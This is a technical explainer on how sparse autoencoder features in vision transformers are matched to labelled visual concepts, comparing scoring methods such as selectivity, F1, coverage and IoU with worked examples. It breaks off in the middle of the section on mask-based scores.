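# Localising sparse autoencoder features to visual concepts in vision transformers

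## What a sparse autoencoder feature is, and what it means to localise one

A vision transformer is a neural network that turns an image into a set of vectors, often a few hundred, and processes them. The individual numbers in these vectors seldom correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on these vectors after the transformer has been trained. It rewrites each vector as a sum of relatively few directions from a dictionary of many thousands. Each direction in the dictionary is a feature (also called a latent, unit, neuron or atom), and many features respond to things people recognise. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024) found features for hens, for nets and for the printed word "milk". Features come without names, so localising a concept means finding which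 features in the dictionary stand for it. A concept here is any visual property that people have labelled in images, such as an object, a part, a colour or a texture.

### How a vision transformer represents an image

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which adapts an architecture built for text with as few changes as possible. The network cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of $P \times P$ pixels. It flattens the pixel values of each patch into one vector and multiplies that by a learned matrix to produce a patch token, a vector of fixed length $D$. With 16-pixel patches, an image of 224 × 224 pixels becomes a 14 × 14 grid of 196 tokens. The network adds a learned position embedding to each token, because nothing else in the token records where its patch was in the image.

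The sequence also includes the CLS token (short for "class"), a vector that belongs to no patch and starts from the same learned value for every image. In the original design, the final classifier takes only the CLS token as input, so training favours networks that gather information about the whole image in that token.

Every layer updates the tokens in two steps. Self-attention can move information from any token to any other, and a two-layer network then transforms each token separately. Each step adds its result to the token, and interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. The "Base" model has twelve layers and $D = 768$.

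Attention reaches across the whole image, so a patch token deep in the network keeps its place in the grid but may carry information from outside its own 256 pixels. This complicates any claim about where in an image a feature fires.

### The autoencoder

Take one vector $x$ of length $D$ from the residual stream at a chosen layer. In the form that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained on patch tokens, the encoder computes

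$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from the result:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Feature $i$ consists of an activation $f_i(x)$, which is a number that depends on the input, and a decoder direction $d_i$, which is the same for every input. The dictionary size $n$ is much larger than $D$. Stevens and colleagues used 24,576 features, and Lim and colleagues used 49,152, which is 64 times the width of their transformer.

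Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1 .$$

The first term rewards faithful reconstruction. The second sums the activations, which favours codes in which most of them are zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Without the second term, a dictionary this large could copy its input perfectly using meaningless features. The loss uses no labels, so any match between a feature and a human concept is a by-product, and a low loss does not guarantee one. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every input with a single active feature and still have no structure worth studying.

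The penalty uses the sum of activations because the number of active features, which one would ideally penalise, has no usable gradient. Penalising the sum also shrinks the activations of features that should be on, and much of the later work on variants is aimed at avoiding this shrinkage.

- ReLU autoencoders are the original kind just described, with negative values cut to zero and the penalty on summed activations left to produce sparsity.
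- TopK autoencoders, which Gao and colleagues scaled up to 16 million features, keep the $K$ largest values for each input and zero the rest, so they need no penalty.
- BatchTopK autoencoders, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the same budget to a whole batch of inputs, so that a complicated input can use more features than a plain one.
- JumpReLU autoencoders, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, learn a separate threshold for each feature, zero everything below it, and penalise the count of active features directly.
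- Matryoshka autoencoders, from Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train nested dictionaries at once, so that the first few features must reconstruct the input without help from the later ones.

(The capital $K$ here counts active features per input. It has nothing to do with the small $k$ that later counts the top-ranked features for a concept.)

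The choice matters for localisation because it determines when a feature counts as firing. Many methods reduce a feature to its binarised activation, 1 if it fires and 0 if it does not. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, count any activation above zero, while Lim and colleagues require a small positive minimum. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that in a ReLU autoencoder, a feature's value before the ReLU can be low but still positive when what it detects is absent. Counting any activation above zero therefore includes weak false positives. A TopK autoencoder removes most of these, but whether a feature fires then depends on the values of the other features. A feature with the same raw value on two patches may fire on the first and not the second, only because more features have higher values on the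 second. With BatchTopK, firing would also depend on the rest of the batch, so it switches to one fixed threshold after training, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains.

The nominal dictionary size can also overstate how many features could represent a concept, because some features are dead, meaning they have permanently stopped activating. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features died when they took no countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest autoencoder when they did.

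Most of this engineering comes from language models, and it is not clear that the settings carry over to vision models. In *Prisma*, an open-source toolkit, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) report around 500 or more active features per patch for autoencoders on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, compared with the usual 12 to 74 per token for the small language model GPT-2. Their TopK autoencoders for CLIP, with $K$ at 64 or 128, still contained features that mixed several concepts.

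### Patch tokens or one vector per image

An autoencoder accepts any vector of the right length, so researchers must choose which tokens to train it on. Joseph and colleagues released separate CLIP autoencoders for all tokens together, for the CLS token alone and for the spatial patches. The choice affects the amount of training data, since 1.3 million images give 1.3 million CLS vectors but, at 196 patches each, about 255 million patch vectors.

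A feature trained on patches has 196 activations per image, which form a 14 × 14 map, whereas a feature trained on the CLS token, or on any other single embedding of the image, has only one activation and therefore no map. Comparing a patch feature with a label for the whole image requires reducing the map to one number, which Lim and colleagues do by counting the patches on which the feature fires. This rule favours features that cover large areas over features for small objects, and a different rule would rank them differently.

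CLS and patch tokens also hold different information. Joseph and colleagues found that the share of CLS features in use rises with depth, while the share of patch features in use falls. They interpret this as information moving from the patches into the CLS token. If so, a concept that a patch autoencoder represents poorly at a late layer may still be present in the CLS token. Lim and colleagues avoided choosing between the two kinds of token by training one autoencoder on both.

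### Which feature, and where it fires

Localising a feature can mean finding it in the autoencoder's dictionary, such as identifying which of 49,152 features stands for "hen", or finding the patches of a given photograph on which it fires. Lim and colleagues treat these separately. They learn what a feature stands for by collecting the images that activate it most, and they see where it fires by using its activations on the patches of one image as a soft mask over the picture. On two images of hens in quite different settings, the same feature fired on the hen in both, while others fired on something found in only one of them, such as a net.

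The answers agree in that example, but they can differ. A feature could fire reliably whenever an image contains a hen, yet fire on patches of grass, because attention can move information about the hen to those patches. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports features in vision transformers that are not spatially localised, and showing the patches that activate such features most strongly may not explain them. From here on, localisation always means the choice of features, and spatial agreement means how well the firing patches coincide with the region that shows the concept.

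### From feature to name, and from name to feature

One way to study features is to pick one and look for a name for it, usually by inspecting the images that activate it most strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) automates this by giving a vision-language model a 3 × 3 grid of a feature's strongest images, with the activation strengths, and having it write one sentence on what the feature detects. The model described one feature as detecting "white and brown dogs". Names found this way tend to be too broad. For example, Gao and colleagues cite a language-model feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" still received a high score.

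Localisation starts from the name and looks for the features. Stevens and colleagues do this with a handful of highlighted patches: they encode each one, add up the codes, and take the features with the largest totals. They then run the naming step on those features. This check is needed because a search that starts from the concept always returns some best candidate, and the positive examples alone cannot show that it is a bad one. For example, they found a feature in CLIP that fires on Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. When they searched for a counterpart in DINOv2, a model trained on images without captions, they found a feature that fired on their Brazilian pictures, but the images that activated it most strongly in the wider collection were of lamps.

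The practice of matching units to labelled concepts goes back to *Network Dissection*, by Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), which studied the units of convolutional networks rather than autoencoder features. They assembled images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures, scenes and colours, recorded where each unit responded most strongly, and scored the overlap with every labelled concept. They then named each unit after its best match. Localisation uses the same scores but fixes the concept and ranks the units. Bau and colleagues also rotated the space of one layer at random, which preserves all its information, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Named concepts therefore do not lie along arbitrary directions, which is part of the case for learning the directions with an autoencoder.

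### Three kinds of label

Localisation depends on what people have labelled. Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit scores badly if it detects something absent from the labels, however clear its meaning.

Image classes are the coarsest kind of label. The standard version of ImageNet has 1.3 million images, each labelled with one of 1,000 classes. A photograph of a dog on a sofa is labelled only "dog", so a sofa feature that correctly activates on it counts as a false positive. Class labels also don't mark a region of the image, so a feature for the usual background of a class can be mistaken for a feature for the class itself.

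Attribute labels give finer detail. CUB, a collection of bird photographs, records whether the bird in each image has properties such as a striped belly. Klotz and colleagues arrange such annotations in a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each attribute and a column for each image, so that they can be compared directly with binarised activations. An image can have many attributes, which removes the sofa problem for every property on the list, but the table still does not record where in the image each attribute appears.

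Of these labels, only masks can test spatial agreement, because they show whether each pixel or patch belongs to the concept. They are laborious to draw, but ADE20K supplies them for a wide range of objects and parts in everyday scenes. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), an autoencoder trained only on ImageNet activations of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2, recovered ADE20K concepts better than k-means clustering, principal component analysis and a matrix factorisation did on almost all measures.

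### When features and concepts do not pair off

Localisation would be simple if every concept had one feature and every feature one concept. It often fails in three ways.

A polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers use sparse autoencoders largely because the units of ordinary networks are polysemantic, which is usually attributed to networks representing more properties than they have dimensions. Sparse autoencoders reduce this mixing but do not eliminate it. The DINOv2 feature that fires on both Brazilian scenes and lamps seems to be polysemantic, although the two sets of images may share a visual property that nobody has identified.

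Feature splitting divides one concept among several features. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives an idealised model. A small dictionary has a parent feature with direction $d$ and activation $z$. A larger dictionary replaces it with children that all have direction $d$. The children divide all the inputs among themselves without overlap, and each has activation $z$ on its own share and zero elsewhere. Their sum is still $zd$, so the reconstruction does not change, but no single child covers the whole concept. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) gives a visual example, comparing dictionaries for CLIP at 4 and 16 times the transformer's width. With the paper's own sparse coding method, a broad golden retriever feature in the smaller dictionary split into several related features in the larger one, which capture different visual attributes. The ReLU and TopK autoencoders in the same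 comparison kept their broad feature almost unchanged, so a larger dictionary does not split every concept.

Whether splitting a concept across several features is a fault depends on the labels. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) shows separate DINOv2 features for the ears, body, face and paws of rabbits. These features split one concept if the class label is "rabbit", but each matches its own concept if the labels name body parts. Split features may also combine in different ways. Klotz and colleagues imagine "striped belly" split into a feature for stripes and a feature for the belly, so the concept is present only if both fire. When a general feature splits into more specific ones, any one of them firing is enough to indicate the general concept.

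Feature absorption occurs when a general feature stops firing on inputs that a more specific feature covers. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) describes a dictionary that contains both a feature for dogs and a feature for pugs. If, hypothetically, the pug feature absorbed its share of the dog feature, the dog feature would fire on every dog except pugs, and the pug feature's direction would combine "dog" and "pug". Absorption lowers the training loss. If the directions for "dog" and "pug" are perpendicular unit vectors and both have activation 1, the activations for a pug sum to $1 + 1 = 2$ with two features but only $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ with one merged feature, and the reconstruction is identical.

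The direct demonstrations of absorption come from simulated data and language models. In a small language model trained on children's stories, the Matryoshka study by Bussmann and colleagues found that a feature for female words stopped firing on "Lily" once a larger dictionary had a feature for that name. Absorption can also be partial. In simulations where the specific property appeared without the general one 5% of the time, *A is for Absorption* (2024) found that the general feature still fired alongside the specific one, but more weakly. Binarising the activations would hide this weakening, but complete absorption would still show up as images that have the concept's label but do not activate its feature.

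## Scoring features by their response to labelled images

Whole-image labels are easier to collect than masks, and they are enough to rank every feature in a dictionary for a given concept. The procedure has four steps.

1. Pass images with the concept, and images without it, through the vision transformer and then the autoencoder. Every feature now has an activation on every patch of every image.
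2. Reduce each feature's activations on an image to a single number. An autoencoder trained on the CLS token skips this step.
3. Compare each feature's numbers on the images with the concept and the images without it, and turn the comparison into a score.
4. Sort the features by score.

Researchers carry out steps 2 and 3 in different ways. These choices, and the choice of images without the concept (the negative images), can change which feature ranks first. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) describes a similar comparison for finding a single direction per concept, and notes that researchers sometimes use only positive images because negative ones can be hard to define. Without negative images, a feature that fires on every photograph scores as well as one that fires only on the concept.

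### From patches to one number per image

Let $a_{ij}$ be the activation of one feature on patch $j$ of image $i$, and let each image have $m$ patches. The usual reductions are the mean, the maximum and the count of active patches:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j} a_{ij}, \qquad \max_j a_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}[a_{ij} > \tau],$$

where the last one counts the patches on which the activation exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

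The mean combines strength and area. The count ignores strength above the threshold, and the maximum ignores area. Suppose a feature for birds' eyes fires at 8 on the two patches that show an eye, but also fires at 0.2 on foliage. Its activations sum to 16 on an image of a bird against a clear sky, and to 20 on an image with no bird but a hundred patches of hedge. The mean therefore ranks the hedge image above the bird image, and so does the count if $\tau$ is below 0.2 (100 patches against 2). The maximum correctly ranks the bird image higher, 8 against 0.2.

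For concepts that fill much of the image, such as sky or grass, the mean and the count are safer because one stray patch hardly changes them. The maximum depends on a single patch, so one error can spoil it. If a feature fired wrongly on 1% of patches, with errors independent across patches, 86% of images with 196 patches would contain at least one error. A rule that counts the feature as active in an image whenever it fires on any patch would then be nearly useless, even though the feature is silent on 99% of the patches where it should be.

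*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) compared several reductions for detecting whether an image contains a concept. It measured detection by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a method misses images or raises false alarms. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects, the most strongly activated tokens alone scored 0.83, the average over tokens 0.67, and the CLS token 0.57. The order was the same on two other image collections, though on one of them the strongest tokens scored only 0.57 against 0.51 for the average. These figures come from directions fitted to labelled data inside a language model that accepts images, so they may not carry over to autoencoder features, which are trained without labels.

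Goldberg and colleagues' explanation is that most patches showing a concept have unremarkable activations. Even at the best layer, only about 40% of the patches labelled with a concept had an activation above the 98th percentile of patches from images without it. Averaging mixes these informative patches with the rest. They also found that most images with the concept contain at least one patch above that percentile, but this shows little on its own, because by definition 2% of patches from images without the concept exceed it too, or about four in an image of 196 patches. The detection scores are much better evidence for looking at the strongest activations.

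Averaging also discards spatial arrangement. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026) makes this point about simple classifiers trained on averaged patch vectors. If such a classifier cannot tell which way a pedestrian faces, one can conclude that individual patches don't encode the orientation in a linearly readable way, but the patches together may still encode it. Likewise, a concept may be encoded across patches even if no feature scores well for it after averaging. Taking the maximum or the count also discards the arrangement.

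Lim and colleagues use two of these reductions for different jobs in PatchSAE, their autoencoder for CLIP. They pick the images that illustrate a feature by its mean activation over patches. To decide which features represent an image, they count patches, and they build up from images to classes by adding the counts:

$$a_i[s] = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[h_{i,j}[s] > \tau\big], \qquad a_c[s] = \sum_{i \in c} a_i[s].$$

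Here $h_{i,j}[s]$ is the activation of feature $s$ on patch $j$ of image $i$, and $c$ is the set of images in one class. The features with the largest $a_c[s]$ represent the class.

Because the class total adds up patches, one photograph in which the feature covers 100 patches counts as much as twenty in which it covers five. The total also leaves out images from other classes, so a feature for plain backgrounds would get a large total for many classes and might appear near the top of each list. Lim and colleagues also compute the same sum over a whole dataset, and a feature that ranks high both there and in a class is unlikely to be specific to that class. Their class ranking doesn't correct for this, but all the scores below do.

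### Scores that use the size of the activations

To compare the scores, suppose a set of 100 images contains 10 that show the concept and 90 that don't. Feature P fires at 10 on two of the concept images and is zero on every other image. Feature Q fires at 1 on all ten concept images and on nine of the others. These activations have already been reduced to one number per image for each feature.

The difference of means subtracts the average activation on the images without the concept from the average on the images with it:

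$$\Delta_i = \mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-}.$$

Feature P averages $20/10 = 2.0$ on the concept images and 0 on the others, so its score is 2.0. Feature Q averages 1.0 on the concept images and $9/90 = 0.1$ on the others, so its score is 0.9. P scores more than twice as high as Q, although it misses eight of the ten concept images.

The score is easy to compute and to read, and researchers often skip the subtraction and inspect the averages alone. *SALVE* (2025) assigns the features of a vision transformer's autoencoder to image classes by their average activation in each class. Its heat maps for two of these features, one dominant for churches and one for English springer spaniels, highlight the building and the dog.

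The difference of means has a weakness, because activations of different features do not share a natural scale. Doubling a feature's activations and halving its decoder direction leaves the reconstruction unchanged but doubles the difference of means. *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* removes this ambiguity in scale by fixing every decoder direction to the same length. This does not help in the example, because P may contribute ten times as much as Q to the vectors on which it fires. A feature that responds very strongly to a few images will still score higher than one that responds moderately to all of them.

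Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, normalise the averages before subtracting. They devised their score for diffusion models, which generate images from text, and they use it to find the features they must block to stop the model drawing a certain object or style. Their autoencoder reads activations from a U-Net, a different architecture from the vision transformer, and the prompt that produced an image takes the place of a human label. They used 80 prompts for each object and 20 for each style. The score of feature $i$ is

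$$s_i = \frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_{j} \mu_j^{+} + \delta} \;-\; \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_{j} \mu_j^{-} + \delta},$$

with sums over all features in the dictionary and a tiny constant $\delta$ that prevents division by zero. They compute it separately for every step of the generation process. Apart from that, nothing in the formula is peculiar to diffusion models. *ESSI* (2026) lists it among four existing ways of getting from a concept to the matching features in vision. The other three train a mapping or a series of classifiers, or solve an optimisation problem over whole sets of features.

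Each fraction is the feature's share of all the activation in its group of images. This helps when images with the concept activate all features more strongly than other images do. For example, if every feature is 20% more active on the concept images, a feature that fires everywhere and averages 10 on other images will average 12 on the concept images. Its difference of means is 2.0, the same as P. If all the features together average 100 on other images and 120 on the concept images, its share is a tenth in both groups and its normalised contrast is zero. Cywiński and Deja say the normalisation is meant to stop features that activate on many concepts from dominating the ranking.

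However, the normalisation does not correct for scale, because it divides every feature's means by the same two totals. If both totals are 100, each score is the difference of means divided by 100, so P scores 0.020 and Q scores 0.009. Cywiński and Deja observe that most features score near zero, and infer that the autoencoder learned only a few features specific to any concept. The low scores are partly a result of the normalisation, because the shares in a group add up to 1, so the typical share among thousands of features is tiny whatever the features represent. The few high scores are more informative, and Cywiński and Deja block the features that have them, using a percentile of the scores as the cut-off.

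### Scores that use only order or firing

The study that trained autoencoders on DINOv3, *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, uses a score that depends only on how a feature orders the images. It takes the maximum over patches and then computes what it calls selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|.$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the two groups, and $U$ is the Mann-Whitney statistic, which compares two samples without assuming anything about their distribution. It is the number of pairs, with one image from each group, in which the image from the first group has the higher activation. A tie counts as half. Equivalently, $U = n_1 n_2 + n_2(n_2+1)/2 - T$, where $T$ is the sum of the second group's ranks when all the images are ranked together from lowest to highest activation. The ratio $U/(n_1 n_2)$ is the chance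 that a random image with the concept activates the feature more than a random image without it. At 0.5 the feature distinguishes the groups no better than chance, and the rest of the formula rescales the distance from 0.5 to range from 0 to 1.

The example has $10 \times 90 = 900$ pairs. P wins the 180 pairs that include one of the two images on which it fires, and ties the other 720 at zero. So $U = 180 + 360 = 540$, the ratio is 0.6, and the selectivity is 0.2. Q wins the 810 pairs that include one of the 81 images on which it does not fire, and ties the 90 pairs that include one of its nine false positives. So $U = 810 + 45 = 855$, the ratio is 0.95, and the selectivity is 0.9.

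Klotz and colleagues go further and keep only whether a feature fires at all. They compare the binarised activation with the label by F1, which combines precision (of the images on which the feature fires, the share that show the concept) with recall (of the images that show the concept, the share on which it fires):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

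$TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ count the correct firings, false firings and misses. In the simplest version of the method, the feature with the highest F1 is the match for an attribute. The method also matches sets of several features, which is a separate problem. Feature P has perfect precision but a recall of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. Feature Q has a precision of $10/19$ and perfect recall, so its F1 is 0.69.

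| Score | Feature P | Feature Q | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 2.0 | 0.9 | P |
| Normalised contrast (both totals at 100) | 0.020 | 0.009 | P |
| Selectivity | 0.2 | 0.9 | Q |
| F1 on binarised activations | 0.33 | 0.69 | Q |

The scores disagree because they treat activation strength differently. In an average, a very large activation on two images can make up for no activation on the other eight. If P fired at 1,000 instead of 10, its difference of means would rise to 200, but its selectivity and F1 would not change. Stronger activation doesn't raise selectivity once an image with the concept outranks the others, or F1 once the feature has fired on it.

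Q is the better feature for deciding whether an image shows the concept, but P may still be useful. If the concept is "dog" and the two images on which P fires are the two pugs, P may be a clean feature for pugs that arose when the autoencoder split "dog" into narrower features. Selectivity and F1 would both rank such a feature low.

Klotz and colleagues deliberately ignore the magnitudes of activations. If a feature responds to two concepts and only the strength of its response tells them apart, they consider that a failure to separate the concepts and want the score to penalise it. The drawback is that the score depends heavily on the threshold. At a threshold of zero, an activation of 0.001 counts the same as one of 10, which matters most for ReLU autoencoders because of their weak false positives. At a threshold of 2, Q would not fire on any image and P would score higher.

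F1 also depends on how common the concept is. A feature that fires on all 100 images in the example scores 0.18, since its precision is 10%. If half the images showed the concept, the same useless feature would score 0.67. An F1 of 0.6 is therefore impressive for a rare attribute, but for an attribute present in half the images it is lower than the score of a feature that fires on every image. Averaging F1 over attributes mixes these cases.

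Selectivity is zero in both cases for a feature that always fires. But because selectivity doesn't depend on how common the concept is, it can be high for a feature that would be hopeless for finding a rare concept in a large collection. For a feature that takes only two values, selectivity is the absolute difference between its recall and the share of other images on which it fires. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images contain the concept, and a feature fires on all 10 and on a tenth of the rest. Its selectivity is 0.9, but 999 of the 1,009 images on which it fires are false positives, and its F1 is 0.02.

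The absolute value in the formula can also mislead, because a feature that fires on every image except those with the concept gets a selectivity of 1. This is useful for comparing two species, since a trait of either one distinguishes them. To localise a concept, one would drop the absolute value to keep the sign.

When the sample is small, irrelevant features can do well on any of these scores by chance, because the search covers so many features. With five images on each side, an irrelevant feature whose activations never tie has a 2 in 252 chance of separating them perfectly. In a dictionary of 16,384 such features, about 130 would do so by chance. Sparse features do tie, mostly at zero, so the real number would differ, but the problem remains. Klotz and colleagues observe this problem with F1 scores, finding that larger dictionaries get better matches even with random weights. They correct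 for it by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder.

### Telling butterflies apart

*Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* tested the selectivity score on real labels, and an expert judged the results. *Heliconius erato* and *Heliconius melpomene* are two butterfly species that have evolved to look almost the same where they live together. Biologists have spent decades cataloguing the small differences in wing pattern that distinguish them. The paper tried to recover these differences from subspecies labels alone.

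The researchers trained Matryoshka autoencoders with TopK activations on DINOv3's patch vectors from 24,800 butterfly images. For each of three mimic pairs, consisting of one subspecies from each of the two species, they ranked the features by selectivity between the two subspecies, using only images of the upper side of the wings. They did not specify which part of a wing to look at in either the training or the ranking. A co-author who specialises in *Heliconius* wing patterns examined the five highest-ranked features for each pair and decided whether each corresponded to a known diagnostic trait.

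The top feature matched a known trait in all three pairs. One responded to the fringe of the hindwing, another to the shape of the rays on the hindwing, and the third to the position of the red patch on the forewing. Three to five of the top five features for each pair matched a known trait. The ranking also revealed a labelling error, as the image labelled *H. melpomene* that activated the ray feature most strongly was actually of *H. erato*.

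Features from layer 22 of the network's 24 consistently reached higher selectivity than features from the last layer. On ordinary scenes, however, the same study found that concepts matched features best in the last layer, so the best layer for one purpose may not be the best for another.

This is encouraging but limited evidence for the score, because it rests on fifteen features judged by one of the researchers. There is also no base rate. The same expert might have recognised known traits in a fair share of lower-ranked features, in which case the matches would be weaker evidence that the ranking works. The features that matched no known trait could be artefacts or differences that nobody has described. The study is framed as a check on known traits and leaves the search for new ones to later work.

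This case also suits image labels. Two mimics seen from the same side differ in little apart from the traits, so if a feature separates them, there is little else it could represent. If the photographers had used a different background for each subspecies, a feature that responds to the background would have scored just as well.

### Features for groups of classes

Labels can also understate how clean a feature is when it stands for something more general than any of them. ImageNet has separate classes for grey whales and killer whales, so a perfect whale feature scores lower on either class because images of the other count as false positives. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with WordNet, the hierarchy of word meanings from which ImageNet took its classes. There, "Pembroke corgi" lies under "corgi",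 which lies under "dog".

For each feature, they take the set $C$ of classes on which it activates and find the lowest point $h$ in the hierarchy that has all of them beneath it. If $L(h)$ is the set of all ImageNet classes under $h$, the coverage of the feature is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}.$$

A feature that activates on every class under "whale" and no other has a coverage of 1. The average distance in the hierarchy from the classes in $C$ up to $h$ measures how general the concept is.

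Olson and colleagues trained autoencoders on the class token of DINOv2, one for each of its 40 layers, so they did not need to reduce patch activations to a single value per image. Of the 491,520 features, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions and none of the network's 61,440 original dimensions. At layer 24, most features activated either on a single class or on a large, mixed collection. Layer 36 had 90 features that activated on several classes and covered their group completely, including features for whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

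The gap between 479 and 6 is hard to attribute to chance, but 479 is only about one feature in a thousand. Some of the 479 may activate on just one class, which automatically gives them a coverage of 1. The 90 features at layer 36 don't have this problem, so they are stronger evidence for general concepts.

Coverage is also brittle, as Olson and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a feature activates on ImageNet's three poodle classes and also on teapots, and the lowest point in the hierarchy above both includes nearly all of the 1,000 classes. Adding teapots lowers the feature's coverage from 1 to about 4 in 1,000, below that of many features with no theme. The score therefore depends heavily on when a feature counts as activating on a class, and the formula does not specify how often or how strongly it has to fire. A lenient rule would include stray classes and lower the scores of good features,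 while a strict one would reduce some messy features to a single class and give them a perfect score.

Coverage also depends on the choice of WordNet, which groups labels by kind. A feature for red things, or for anything photographed under water, gets low coverage however consistent it is, because those things belong to many different kinds. Researchers also use label entropy to measure how many labels a feature responds to, but it doesn't measure whether WordNet groups those labels together.

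### What a label for the whole image cannot show

All these scores measure whether a feature and a label occur in the same images. They therefore distinguish poorly between things that usually appear together, and can rank a feature for the wrong thing above an imperfect feature for the right one. Suppose that in another invented set of 100 photographs, ten show boats on water and five others show water without a boat. A water feature that fires on exactly those fifteen has an F1 of 0.80 for "boat". A boat feature that fires on six of the ten boat photographs and no others has an F1 of 0.75. The gap in selectivity is larger, with 0.94 for the water feature and 0.60 for the boat feature.

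Adding images without the concept can help if they show what the competing feature responds to. With 30 added photographs of empty water, the water feature's F1 falls to 0.36 and the boat feature's stays at 0.75, so F1 now correctly ranks the boat feature first. Selectivity still ranks the water feature first, at 0.71 against 0.60, because its 35 false positives are a modest share of the 120 images without boats. The boat feature ranks first on selectivity only once more than 40% of the images without boats show water.

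This remedy requires someone to suspect that the feature responds to water, and to find images of water without boats. Some things rarely appear without the object they accompany. For example, few photographs show a boat's wake without the boat. Parts of an object raise the same difficulty. A feature for masts will do well for "sailing boat" under any of the scores, and the labels give no basis for deciding whether to accept it as the feature for the whole boat.

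Klotz and colleagues conclude that a feature may match an attribute well because of co-occurring objects or the background, without encoding the attribute itself. They then edit single attributes in images, which directly separates each attribute from what usually appears with it. A simpler check is to look at which parts of the image produce the feature's activation. Olson and colleagues did this for their whale feature, which might have been a feature for the sea, by mapping the image regions responsible for it. In the pictures they show, of killer whales and grey whales, the maps highlight the animals. Inspecting a few pictures by eye is not enough to check a dictionary of thousands of features. Masks make it possible to check every feature at once, by scoring each one on the patches that show the concept rather than on the whole image.

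## Scoring features against marked regions of the image

A mask labels every patch of an image, so a score computed over patches can distinguish a boat feature from a water feature even when both fire in exactly the same photographs.

### From pixels to patches

Because masks label pixels and features fire on patches, mask labels are usually converted to patch labels by majority vote, with each patch taking the label that covers the most pixels. This works well inside large regions but badly for thin objects. A lamp post 5 pixels wide covers 80 of the 256 pixels in a 16 × 16 patch, so if sky covers the other 176, the patch is labelled sky. A feature that fires along the whole post is then scored as having only false positives.

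Researchers can instead exclude mixed patches from the score, but this also excludes every object too small to fill a patch. Or they can enlarge the activation map to the size of the image and compare it with the mask pixel by pixel. This keeps the lamp post in the mask, but a map made of 16-pixel squares cannot match its outline.

### What each score rewards

Let $M$ be the set of patches on which a feature fires and $C$ the set that show the concept. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of patches in both sets by the number in either:

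$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap C|}{|M \cup C|} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}.$$

Patch-level F1 is the F1 of the previous section with patches in place of images. Since $F_1 = 2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, F1 and IoU rank features identically on any one pool of patches. The choice of pool matters more than the choice of score, because averaging IoU image by image gives a distant car the same weight as a car that fills the frame, while pooling the patches of all images gives the large car most of the weight. Both scores penalise a feature for missing part of the region. If wheels take up a tenth of a car, a feature that fires on exactly the wheels has an IoU of only 0.1 for "car".

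IoU and F1 use binarised activations, so they depend on the firing threshold. Average precision needs no threshold because it uses only the order of the activations. It ranks all patches from strongest to weakest activation. For each patch that shows the concept, it calculates the share of patches showing the concept from the top of the ranking down to and including that patch, then averages those shares. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over classes. A feature that orders patches at random gets an average precision close to the concept's share of all patches, so chance performance is higher for common concepts than for rare ones.

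The one-feature logistic probe also uses the size of the activations. For a patch with activation $z$ and label $y$ (1 if it shows the concept, 0 if not), it predicts a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-(wz+b)})$ and chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[-y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)\big].$$

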